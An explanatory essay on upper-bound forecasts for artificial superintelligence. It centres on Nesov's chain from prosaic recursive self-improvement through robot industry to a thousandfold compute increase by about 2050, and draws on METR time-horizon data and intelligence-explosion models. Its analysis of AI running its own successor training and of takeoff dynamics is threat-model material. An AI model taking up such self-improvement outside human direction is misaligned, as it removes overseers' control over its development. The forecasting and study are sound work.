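# Upper bounds on the arrival of artificial superintelligence: automated engineering, robot industry and the difficulty of remaining breakthroughs

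## What the argument claims

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI far more capable than the best humans, and than large organisations of them, in nearly every field. Forecasts usually give the year by which the forecaster thinks ASI has a 50% chance of existing. Some forecasters instead estimate how late ASI could arrive if nobody soon finds the ideas that today's AI lacks. Their estimate is an upper bound, a date by which ASI should have become possible if certain stated conditions hold.

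It is hard to predict when a new idea will arrive. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, describe four routes to superintelligence: more computing power and data, new kinds of algorithm, large groups of AI systems working together, and AI that improves AI. Only the first has a historical record to extrapolate from, and they call forecasts that reach past a change of paradigm "quite vacuous". In *When AI builds itself* (2026), the AI company Anthropic describes a future, which it thinks unlikely, where progress flattens out until somebody finds a new idea, perhaps a replacement for the transformer, the network design behind all the current leading models. An upper-bound argument tries to identify a time by which so much research would have been done that even a very elusive idea ought to have been found, so it doesn't have to predict when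 the idea will arrive.

Vladimir Nesov, who writes on the forum LessWrong about AI hardware and its likely growth, made an argument of this kind in 2026 in *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff*. In his scenario, AI built by current methods learns to do engineering and makes robots useful. The robots build more robots, factories and chips. After computing power rises a thousandfold, even slow AI research does centuries' worth of work in a short time. Nesov puts the end of this process at about 2050.

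### The terms, and how developers make a model

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can learn and do the cognitive work humans do, at a competitive cost. Genewein and colleagues place it at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. Their bar for artificial superintelligence (ASI) is much higher. An ASI would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and would do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. Nesov, in a series of shorter posts, also wants a demanding definition and complains that people are diluting "ASI" to mean robustly above-human competence. An AI that could replace any single employee but could not outdo any research field would meet neither definition.

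Compute is computing power, or the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) that a developer uses to train or run a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, notes that the word covers both the hardware and the calculations it performs.

Developers train current models in two main stages. In pretraining, a neural network reads an enormous body of text and learns to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. This gives it a great deal of knowledge but doesn't train it to answer questions. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to the second stage, post-training, gives the example of a freshly pretrained model that is asked for the capital of France. The model may continue with a question about the capital of Germany, because quiz questions usually appear in lists. Post-training now relies heavily on reinforcement learning with verifiable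 rewards, in which the model attempts tasks whose results a program can check, such as whether an answer matches or code passes its tests, and training strengthens whatever led to success. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) credits mainly this technique for the recent jumps in performance on mathematics and long coding tasks. Pretraining alone takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

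A model can reason about a new problem while people use it, but according to Nesov it gains deep new skills only when its developer trains the next version. Nesov therefore considers continual learning the most important missing idea. A model capable of continual learning would gain lasting new skills during use, without damaging its old skills or requiring its developer to train a new model.

### From Good's explosion to three feedback loops

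In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine able to surpass humans at every intellectual activity could also design better machines, since designing machines is one of those activities. Those machines would design still better ones. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

The process is now called recursive self-improvement (RSI). AI does the work that produces better AI, which then does that work better. Anthropic uses the term for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and says of its own progress, "We are not there yet".

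Good's sketch leaves out how long each round takes. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls this the generation time and analyses mathematically how it affects growth. Growth can be faster than exponential without approaching infinity at a finite date, which would require the generation time to fall rapidly towards zero. So even if AI builds AI with no human involvement, each round can still be rather slow.

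How slowly this happens depends on which part of AI development AI has taken over. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three feedback loops.

| Loop | What AI does in it | Main delay in one round |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Finds better algorithms, training data and training methods | Training a new model: about three months |
| Chip technology | Designs better chips and better ways to make them | Fitting the new technology into factories and printing a stock of chips: many months |
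| Chip production | Runs robots that mine, build and operate chip factories, and so make more chips | Building new factories: years |

Forethought, a research organisation, expects AI to take over software work first, then chip design, then chip production. Software work is entirely virtual, and AI companies can watch their own staff do it. Chip design is also virtual, but much of the know-how passes from master to apprentice at other companies, and the experiments happen in physical laboratories. Chip production needs robots, and robotics has progressed slowly.

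Whether a loop speeds up once it runs by itself depends on how much output grows when input doubles. If twice the research effort yields more than twice the result, each doubling arrives sooner than the last. If it yields less, progress jumps when automation is introduced and then slows. Forethought estimates about a 50% chance that the software loop would accelerate alone, about 75% for the software and chip-technology loops together, and about 90% for all three, leaving aside regulation, conflict and other human obstacles. Forethought calls these rough judgements, but their order makes sense because twice as many robots can build roughly twice as many robots, at least while raw materials last, and no such simple rule applies to ideas.

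A software-only explosion is rapid, self-feeding progress from better algorithms on existing chips, for which the first loop is enough. Some sources, including Nesov's post, call this a software-only singularity, and it is what Nesov means by "takeoff". An industrial explosion is self-feeding growth of physical production, once robots and automated factories can build more robots and factories. Nesov's argument combines the two in an unusual way. The software loop closes first, as Forethought expects, but runs too slowly for takeoff. The production loop then supplies compute until the software loop is fast enough to yield the remaining breakthroughs.

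### The chain of dates

In Nesov's baseline, recursive self-improvement (RSI) comes first and leads to AGI, with no takeoff for years. Nesov contrasts this with the usual story, in which AGI quickly leads to RSI and then to takeoff. In what Nesov calls prosaic RSI, AI built by current methods runs the whole process of training its successor, but learns only as fast as it can train successors. Each round of that process, or model-building cycle, takes weeks to months and consists of finding what the model lacks, creating training tasks that teach it, and training the next model. The model therefore learns slowly, even though it thinks very fast, producing text at 100 to 1,000 times human speed.

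Four dated steps follow in *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff*.

1. **2028–2032: prosaic RSI.** AI takes over the model-building cycle. Since the cycle can fill any gap in skill that comes to light, Nesov counts the whole process, and not any one model in it, as AGI. (The early end of the range has company: Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave better than 60% odds in May 2026 that an AI would fully train its successor by the end of 2028, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported.)

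2. **2030–2034: useful general robots.** Within two to three years these slow-learning AGIs make robots useful for almost everything. Novel engineering still costs them many model-building cycles, which is why the step takes years. Demand for robots then far outruns supply, and manufacturers begin to convert.

3. **2034–2039: machine industry matches human industry.** The conversion lasts another three to five years. Nesov's guides here are the size of the car industry and the speed with which companies expanded AI computing after ChatGPT. At the end of it an industry run by robots and AGIs can support as large a build-out of compute as human industry can.

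4. **2044–2050: a thousandfold more compute.** If the automated industry doubles in size every year, ten years multiply it by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and the compute it supplies grows in proportion.

Nesov estimates that by then a model-building cycle will take a thousandth of the time it used to. If the missing breakthrough would take 300 years at the research pace of the early 2030s, it would take less than four months at a thousand times that pace. Nesov makes the same point more generally, saying that innovations that would have taken centuries would come within months. Because the speed-up builds gradually over the preceding decade, the breakthrough would probably arrive before the speed-up reaches a thousandfold, "probably by 2040-2045, but certainly by 2050".

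The argument relies on robots because Nesov sees no quicker way to increase compute a thousandfold. Compute has grown very quickly since 2022, but Nesov expects growth to slow from 2028, and sharply from about 2032. By then, chip output would be limited by the supply of skilled labour and of EUV machines (the extreme-ultraviolet lithography tools needed to print the most advanced chips), and the retirement of old chips would offset a growing share of the new supply. Models good enough to run their own training would therefore appear just as human industry becomes unable to keep multiplying their compute.

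The argument relies little on better chip designs, the middle one of Forethought's loops. Nesov holds that transistors no longer shrink much. Forethought is more optimistic and sees room for the current kind of chip technology to improve about a hundredfold. If Forethought is right, less of the thousandfold increase has to come from new factories and the date moves earlier, which would not undermine an upper bound. Forethought also estimates that chip production could raise effective compute about 100,000-fold using energy captured on Earth, so a thousandfold increase looks physically plausible.

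Every step in the argument before the last requires only competent engineering from AI. In the argument, robots can multiply without anyone inventing continual learning or a successor to the transformer.

### Why the bound can be 2050 and the even odds 2032

A median forecast is the date by which a forecaster thinks the event is 50% likely to have happened. An upper bound is a date far into the late tail of the forecast, and it depends on explicit conditions. The same person can hold both without contradiction. In the discussion under the post, Nesov gives a 50% chance of takeoff by 2032, before the slowdown in compute has properly begun, and still defends the upper bound.

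Someone who needs to reach a station, and does not know whether a bus will come, can set out on foot. If the walk takes 40 minutes, then 40 minutes is the latest arrival, however unreliable the buses. A bus after five minutes would mean an early arrival and would leave the calculation about walking perfectly correct. In symbols, let *T*<sub>idea</sub> be the date at which somebody finds the missing breakthrough without the help of the industrial explosion, and *T*<sub>chain</sub> the date at which the four steps have made research fast enough to find it anyway. ASI becomes possible at whichever comes first:

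*T*<sub>ASI</sub> = min(*T*<sub>idea</sub>, *T*<sub>chain</sub>) ≤ *T*<sub>chain</sub>

The inequality holds even though nobody knows *T*<sub>idea</sub> to within decades. A breakthrough in 2029 would make *T*<sub>ASI</sub> early but would not violate the upper bound. Nesov says a breakthrough could come at any moment, with enough compute already in place to develop it much further.

Several readers did not realize that the dates were an upper bound. One asked how superintelligence could be so much further off than 2030, given how fast models had been improving. Another took the post to predict the longest period without major inventions since people learned to fly. The title probably added to the confusion, since "twenty years from RSI to takeoff" reads like an estimate of the wait. Nesov replied that a long wait was merely "not too unlikely", and so worth planning for. A reader who did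 take the dates as an upper bound found them reasonable, and would only have put the mass production of robots a few years earlier, because investors and governments will pay for a strategic industry before it turns a profit.

The two kinds of forecast also depend on different evidence. If the automated industry doubled every two years instead of every year, the last step would take 20 years and the bound would be about a decade later. The even odds on 2032 would not change, because they depend on what researchers might find before this industry exists. A promising result in continual learning would change those odds but not the bound.

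Nesov gives two slightly different bounds. The post says 2050, while in the discussion Nesov says that takeoff will not come after 2060 "without a ban/pause or another disruption", which is the main condition. The post describes its date as a bound on when superintelligence becomes feasible, so the argument would still hold if people could build ASI in 2050 but chose not to.

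## Dating the automation of engineering and AI research

Nesov's chain of dates starts when AI can run the whole model-building cycle, some time between 2028 and 2032. Nesov counts the later steps from that point, so each year of delay in reaching it adds a year to the upper bound.

### What AI has to take over

People still do several jobs in the model-building cycle. A developer's staff write the training tasks and, for each task, a grader, a program that decides whether an attempt succeeded. They run small experiments to see which tasks and settings help, then watch the next model's training run for weeks in case something breaks. Prosaic RSI requires AI to do all of this without people. The AI must then use the cycle to learn new kinds of engineering, because making robots useful, and later running factories and chip plants, will raise problems its training never covered.

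AI can help human engineers a great deal without fully automating their work. Suppose AI does nine-tenths of a job instantly and people do the remaining tenth at their old speed. The job then goes ten times faster, and extra compute can't speed it up further. That speedup would be very valuable to a company, but Nesov's chain would stall, because its last step multiplies compute a thousandfold while the number of human researchers stays about the same.

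Full automation might not speed anything up at first, because the main delay in the cycle is waiting for training runs to finish.

In *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff*, Nesov dates the automation of engineering and AI research by model size. Nesov thinks today's largest models are probably slightly too small to learn the necessary skills, and that the bigger models of 2028–2031 will very likely be large enough. The post has no measurements to support this, but other people have measured what AI can do, and their results provide a separate check on the dates.

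### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks progress by the length of the tasks that models can finish. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the method, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take over tasks that the model completes half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages their successful times. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve for the chance of success *p* on a task that takes a human *t* hours:

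*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*β*</sup>)

The time horizon is *h*, since *p* is one half when *t* equals *h*. The exponent *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

A model with a horizon of two hours may succeed reliably on some two-hour tasks and fail reliably on others, rather than having an even chance on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Task lengths are based on how long a human takes, and an AI that succeeds usually finishes several times faster.

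The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recounted that it reached about five hours with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve with Opus 4.6, released only two and a half months later. By then METR was running out of hard tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the enlarged suite METR (2026) introduced in January took people eight hours or longer, and the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

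For their November study, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) therefore added tasks that take people far longer and open-ended tasks that no program can grade. On the new tasks with checkable answers, public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The models usually matched or beat the skilled humans whom METR tested on coding and optimisation.

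Models did much worse on work that calls for judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than humans did. The failure at designing evaluations casts more doubt on Nesov's dates, because an evaluation consists largely of tasks and graders, and writing these is one of the first jobs in the model-building cycle. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on the hard-to-score tasks too, but a doubling time measured on checkable tasks can't be used to predict when models will do the hard-to-score ones well.

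ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizon estimates were less certain, and a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, horizons grow by that factor in a little over four months, so such an error would move forecast dates by only about that long.

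### From a day's work to a month's

The horizon has to double about 2.6 times to grow from 27 hours to 167 hours, or a month of full-time work. At 3.6 months per doubling, this takes nine and a half months from November 2026, so models would succeed at half of month-long projects from about September 2027. Growing from 27 hours to 2,000 hours, or a year of work, takes 6.2 doublings, so the horizon would reach a year in about October 2028.

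METR's older estimate was a doubling every seven months. At that pace the month-long project arrives in mid-2028 and the year-long one in mid-2030.

This arithmetic assumes that the trend continues and that each doubling is no harder than the last. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested the second assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. For an AI, going from tasks that take humans three minutes to tasks that take 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes, difficulty for AI tracked human time more closely, which is mildly reassuring, but few of the tasks were longer than a day.

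*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year and expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027. Companies had been getting quick gains by giving reinforcement learning a larger share of their compute, and that share was already too large to keep raising. The slowdown had not arrived by November, when time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, which is still a tenfold increase per year.

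The calculation also assumes that succeeding half the time is good enough. This is often true when a program can pick out the good attempts, as with code that must pass tests. But retrying doesn't help with tasks that a model fails every time, and in a project with ten stages, each with a 50% success rate, somebody still has to do the stages that the AI can't.

### AI research inside the laboratories

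AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, now write most of the code at the leading laboratories. Kahn's *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) reported that agents at OpenAI do three days' work for each day that a human researcher works. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale a system up.

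OpenAI published further measurements in November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex programming tasks on inference software, which runs finished models. Monitoring training runs is therefore close to automated, well ahead of complex inference programming, which still needs people.

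These figures measure the amount of work done, and a company can do far more work without its models improving any faster. To find out whether Anthropic's models were improving faster, METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, from August to October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They estimated that the models had been improving since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) on an index that combines many benchmarks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

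*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the acceleration. The 1.9 figure would then imply that AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times. METR also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

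METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a similar number from a different method, a small randomised trial. Participants tried to make a training script run faster with the help of either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. Nobody worked without AI, so the trial measures the newer model's speedup over the older one.

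Comparing developers' work with and without AI has become difficult. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), models from early 2025 slowed experienced open-source developers down, while later models sped them up. By February 2026, some developers were refusing to take part or withholding the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, so METR no longer considered the method reliable.

All this evidence concerns AI's help with the work, but it bears on full automation because that help has grown so quickly. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) called the Anthropic findings a strong reason to expect full automation of AI research sooner, but left open whether a shortage of compute would limit progress afterwards.

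The laboratories' own dates are early. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but the system it describes would work under human supervision, so meeting the target would not necessarily complete Nesov's first step. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's models of July 2026 may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and automation is plausibly near complete by the end of that year. Anthropic's Jack Clark gave a more restrained forecast, with better than 60% odds by the end of 2028.

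### Why checkable tasks may overstate progress

Most of this evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Reinforcement learning works best on such tasks, so models should improve fastest on them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found acceleration on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

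METR's tasks are tidy in other ways. They come with full instructions and don't depend on earlier conversations or on knowing a company's code. The people timed for the human baseline are like new hires, and an employee who already knew the project would often be quicker. METR has also found that AI performance drops substantially when people judge the result as a whole instead of letting a program score it.

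Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on Epoch's general index of AI capability.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the horizons that models' benchmark scores imply, at 80% success, with those from real work inside OpenAI and Google. The benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict.

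Part of the gap may come from tasks nobody could have done, an objection Naam discusses. Employees sometimes ask for things that are impossible or too vague to attempt. If 15% of requests are like that, a model must succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If the share is above 20%, no model can reach 80%. A horizon at 80% success is therefore a strict standard for messy work.

Even taken at face value, a fortyfold gap delays the dates by only 19 months at the current pace, or just over three years at the older one. Forty is about 2<sup>5.3</sup>, so closing the gap takes 5.3 more doublings.

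| Projects that models complete half the time | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One month long, like METR's tasks | Autumn 2027 | Mid-2028 |
| One year long, like METR's tasks | Autumn 2028 | Mid-2030 |
| One month long, with a fortyfold gap for real work | Spring 2029 | Mid-2031 |
| One year long, with a fortyfold gap for real work | Spring 2030 | Mid-2033 |

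The lower two rows take a ratio measured at 80% success and apply it at 50%, which is crude. They also assume that AI improves as quickly on real work as on tests, and this assumption affects the dates much more than the size of the gap does. If the horizon for real work doubled only once a year, models would not reach month-long projects until late 2034.

### Engineering outside software

The evidence is thinnest for the engineering that robots and factories need. METR's tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the OpenAI and Anthropic figures concern AI research. None of this work tests whether an AI can design a gearbox or a power supply, or find out why a chip plant is producing faulty wafers. METR later found similar exponential trends in other fields but very different time horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ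 by several orders of magnitude.

If AI's horizon in mechanical engineering is a thousandth as long as its horizon in software, it would need ten doublings to reach the current software level. That would take three years at the current pace, about as long as Nesov allows between automated AI research and useful robots. At seven months per doubling, it would take almost six years.

Simulators can check some physical engineering, such as whether a circuit computes the right function or a bracket bears its load, and developers can turn these tests into graders. A change to a manufacturing process is harder to check because the result may appear only after weeks of production. Chipmaking also relies on apprenticeship, which leaves less written material to train on.

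Nesov partly allows for this by setting aside years for novel engineering, during which people still run industry at human pace. An AI could also take over AI research without knowing how to run a chip plant, so weakness in physical engineering would delay the robots more than the automation of AI research.

### Is 2028–2032 early or late?

As a forecast, 2028–2032 looks about right, and perhaps a little late. Most of the dates in the table fall within or before that range, and the laboratories are aiming for its early end. People who follow the field closely have also tended to underestimate progress. Mowshowitz recalls that Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up research by 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, whereas METR estimated that the pace at Anthropic had roughly doubled. Cotra wrote in March that her January forecasts already felt "much too conservative", but her median forecast for the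 end of the year, a horizon of 24 hours, was close to METR's November figure of 27 hours.

An upper bound needs a late date that AI is unlikely to miss, and 2032 is less secure. AI would not manage year-long projects until after 2032 if the older doubling time returns and real work is forty times harder than the tests. The trend may also weaken before then, because horizons have grown during a period of very fast compute growth, which Nesov expects to slow from 2028. *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* predicts a thousandfold speed-up by about 2050 only if AI takes over the cycle before the sharp slowdown of 2032. The most likely reason for missing that date is that models lack judgement. If they still can't design training tasks and evaluations that experts find useful, people will have to stay in the cycle even if AI can finish very long coding tasks. A more cautious late date for this step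 would be 2035, which moves the bound from 2050 to 2053.

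## Estimating how fast such AI would learn

The robots and factories in Nesov's timetable matter only if AI that runs its own development still takes a long time to reach superintelligence. If that took only a year or two, nobody would need a thousandfold increase in compute. Nesov expects it to take much longer because current models think very quickly but learn slowly.

### Fast reasoning, slow learning

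Even at a hundred times human speed, the low end of Nesov's range, a model could do almost 17 years' worth of thinking in two months. Its deep skills would not change in that time unless the developer trained a successor. The model can keep notes and reread them, but this is a poor substitute for practice, just as reading a good book on chess doesn't by itself make a beginner play well.

According to Nesov, this matters because inventions build on one another. An inventor goes one step beyond what people already understand, and others learn that step before taking the next. A very clever model might take larger steps than a person, but it would gain little if it had to wait months to learn each one.

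Suppose an invention is 60 such steps away. If each step required two months of waiting, the waiting alone would take ten years, however fast the model thought. If each wait were a thousand times shorter, the total wait would be less than four days.

A comment under *beliefs and position mid 2026*, another LessWrong post, explains why the argument needs this premise. Even if models never became smarter than people, models that thought a hundred times faster could do theoretical research a hundred times faster, and would probably soon find better algorithms unless something held them back. The usual suggestion is that models need too much data to learn anything new. The comment mostly rejects this, because reinforcement learning has already brought models to world-class performance with a reasonable number of training tasks. It instead attributes the delay to the wait for the next model.

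Recent mathematics is evidence against a strict version of the premise. Patel (2026) points out in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, in 88 hours. Building a new model takes far longer. Mathematics may be unusually favourable, since a proved result stays proved and later steps can rely on it without any new skill. Nesov accepts that models could get around slow learning if a few long steps were enough. The premise therefore applies to breakthroughs that require many steps, each depending on skills the model doesn't yet have.

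### One model-building cycle, step by step

1. **Finding a gap.** The developer looks for work that the current model does badly, often because it is slightly unfamiliar.

2. **Choosing skills to practise.** A vague goal such as good scientific judgement gives training nothing to aim at. Staff look for narrower skills that contribute to it and that a program or another model can grade. People learn in a similar way, and Nesov thinks philosophy suffers because philosophers have found so few exercises of this kind.

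3. **Building the practice tasks.** invertedpassion (2026), in *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, gives the example of a company buyout across borders. An expert sets up a simulated workplace with documents, spreadsheets and criteria for success. AI companies buy such environments by the thousand, from an industry now worth about $10 billion.

4. **Training.** The developer may pretrain a new, larger model, and then uses reinforcement learning to train it on the new tasks.

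5. **Testing and release.** The new model's failures show what to work on in the next round.

AI agents are already speeding up the preparation, and invertedpassion expects them to even help interview the experts. They can't speed up the training run in the same way, because it lasts until the chips have done a certain amount of arithmetic.

Suppose preparation takes two weeks and training takes eight. If AI did the preparation instantly, the cycle would shrink from ten weeks to eight and so run 1.25 times as fast. In general, if the human work takes time *H* and the computing takes time *C*, removing people speeds up the cycle by a factor of

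(*H* + *C*) / *C*

This factor is large only if people take much longer over their part than the chips take over theirs.

Anthropic's experience is consistent with this. In May, the company said its model Claude had written 80% of its merged code (Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). Patel reports that the share of Anthropic's AI research led by Claude rose from under 1% in February to over 26% in August. Yet METR estimated that the company's models were improving only 1.9 times as fast as before. Waiting for compute may explain why so much automation brought such a moderate speed-up, but people still make many of the important decisions, which could explain it equally well.

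A developer could shorten the training run by using a smaller model. Nesov objects that a smaller model couldn't run the cycle, which is probably slightly beyond even today's largest models. This objection weakens as better algorithms let small models do what once required large ones.

Nesov thinks chips designed to produce text faster wouldn't help much, because they don't reduce the number of operations training requires. Spreading the training run over more chips would help, but there aren't enough. The model Nesov expects in 2031 would already need 10 gigawatts' worth of chips, so training it a thousand times faster would need 10 terawatts' worth.

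### The case for a software-only explosion

Better software would reduce the number of operations needed. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask what would happen if AI could do all AI research while the stock of chips stayed the same.

Training a model takes far more compute than running one copy of it, so the chips that trained a leading model in 2025 could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies afterwards. Eth and Davidson expected this number to rise to many millions within a few years. They estimated that AI software was doubling in efficiency about every six months, meaning that the same result took half as much compute. They thought that with so many copies working as researchers, each doubling might take only a month or two.

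Discoveries also get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. Eth and Davidson illustrate these two opposing effects with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Whenever efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many researchers.

| | Papers needed for each successive doubling | Researchers at work | Months each doubling takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress slows | 2, 6, 18 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 3, 4.5 |
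| Progress accelerates | 2, 3, 4.5 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 |

In the second row, each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. Even an endless series of doublings would take only eight months in total, so the model predicts infinite progress by then. Eth and Davidson don't expect that, because physical limits would stop it, but a great deal of progress could happen first.

Outside the imaginary example, they use a number *r*, which says how many times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Each doubling of software then takes

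2<sup>(1/*r*) − 1</sup>

times as long as the last. If *r* is 1, doublings arrive at a steady pace. If *r* is above 1, so that doubling the research effort more than doubles software efficiency, progress accelerates. With *r* at 3 and a first doubling that takes a month, the next three would take 19, 12 and 7.6 days. With *r* at 0.7, each doubling would take 35% longer than the last, but software would still improve about thirtyfold in the first year.

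Eth and Davidson collected estimates of *r* from several fields, most of them from Epoch AI.

| Field | Estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, a kind of optimisation | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Data efficiency of reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |

Eth and Davidson consider the estimate of *r* for image recognition the most relevant to modern AI, but its 90% range runs from 0.8 to 2.4, on both sides of the threshold. The estimates also leave out much of the gain from post-training and from entirely new abilities. Allowing for these, they put *r* for AI software at roughly 1 to 4.

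An important objection is that AI research needs experiments, which need compute, and all the estimates come from periods when compute was growing. Researchers may have found better algorithms largely because they had more chips to test them on, or because each new scale of compute made new, easy discoveries possible. If so, progress could slow sharply once compute stopped growing. One reader of Nesov's post claimed that more than 90% of algorithmic progress depends on growth in compute. Another found the argument partly convincing, but thought the data made it weaker than it first appears.

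Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. Researchers can also learn much about large models from small experiments. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. AI researchers could also design experiments more carefully, stop unpromising ones early and concentrate on improvements that need little compute. Eth and Davidson still lower their estimate of *r* to between 0.5 and 2 because of the objection.

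They also consider the wait for training, which is Nesov's main concern. Developers choose how long to train a model, and when progress is fast they have good reason to finish sooner. If better algorithms made training 30 times as efficient, a developer could train a model ten times as demanding in a third of the time. Suppose the first run takes time *T* and every later run takes a fraction *k* of the time of the one before. Then all the runs together, however many there are, take no longer than

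*T* / (1 − *k*)

If the first training run takes two months and each later run takes *k* times as long as the one before, all the runs together take at most eight months when *k* is 0.75 and 20 months when *k* is 0.9. On this account, training delays an intelligence explosion but does not prevent it, as long as software keeps improving fast enough to shorten each run. Davidson estimated that with retraining, the path from automated research to superhuman AI would take up to three times as long.

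Eth and Davidson gave a 30% to 60% chance that a software-only explosion would follow full automation of AI research if the number of chips stayed fixed and nobody intervened. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reported that Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) accepted that AI was making AI research much easier and expected a year or more of rapid progress, but didn't think this would lead to a fast takeoff.

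### How the length of a generation limits acceleration

The philosopher Toby Ord shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that such models produce extreme growth partly because they treat progress as continuous. In the continuous form of Eth and Davidson's model, the level of software *S* grows at a rate proportional to *S*<sup>2 − 1/*r*</sup>. Whenever *r* is above 1, so is the exponent, and *S* reaches infinity at a finite date. The equation assumes that every improvement immediately starts helping with the next one.

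An improvement has to go into a new model or tool before it can help. If the length of one such round, the generation time, is always two months, only six generations fit into a year, and six finite improvements add up to a finite total.

Growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if the generations shorten fast enough for their total length to be finite. If they last a year, then half a year, a third, a quarter and so on, the total grows without limit. If the first lasts a year and each later one lasts half as long as the one before, the total is two years. Ord takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI researchers doubling the speed of the chips they run on. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers then work twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third half a year, and so on, and their speed becomes infinite after four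 years.

Ord thinks a real generation is highly unlikely to become arbitrarily short. Designing a successor to today's chip-printing technology takes decades, and designing better pretraining takes months. An AI can redesign its scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) in seconds, but the gains would probably run out soon if the model stayed the same. Ord therefore expects the training runs in Eth and Davidson's calculation would eventually stop getting shorter.

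Ord thinks that in a plausible explosion, progress would accelerate while AI took over from people, then settle into steady exponential growth at a much faster rate, and finally level off. That could still be very dangerous, because even a tenfold speedup in research would bring a decade's worth of progress each year.

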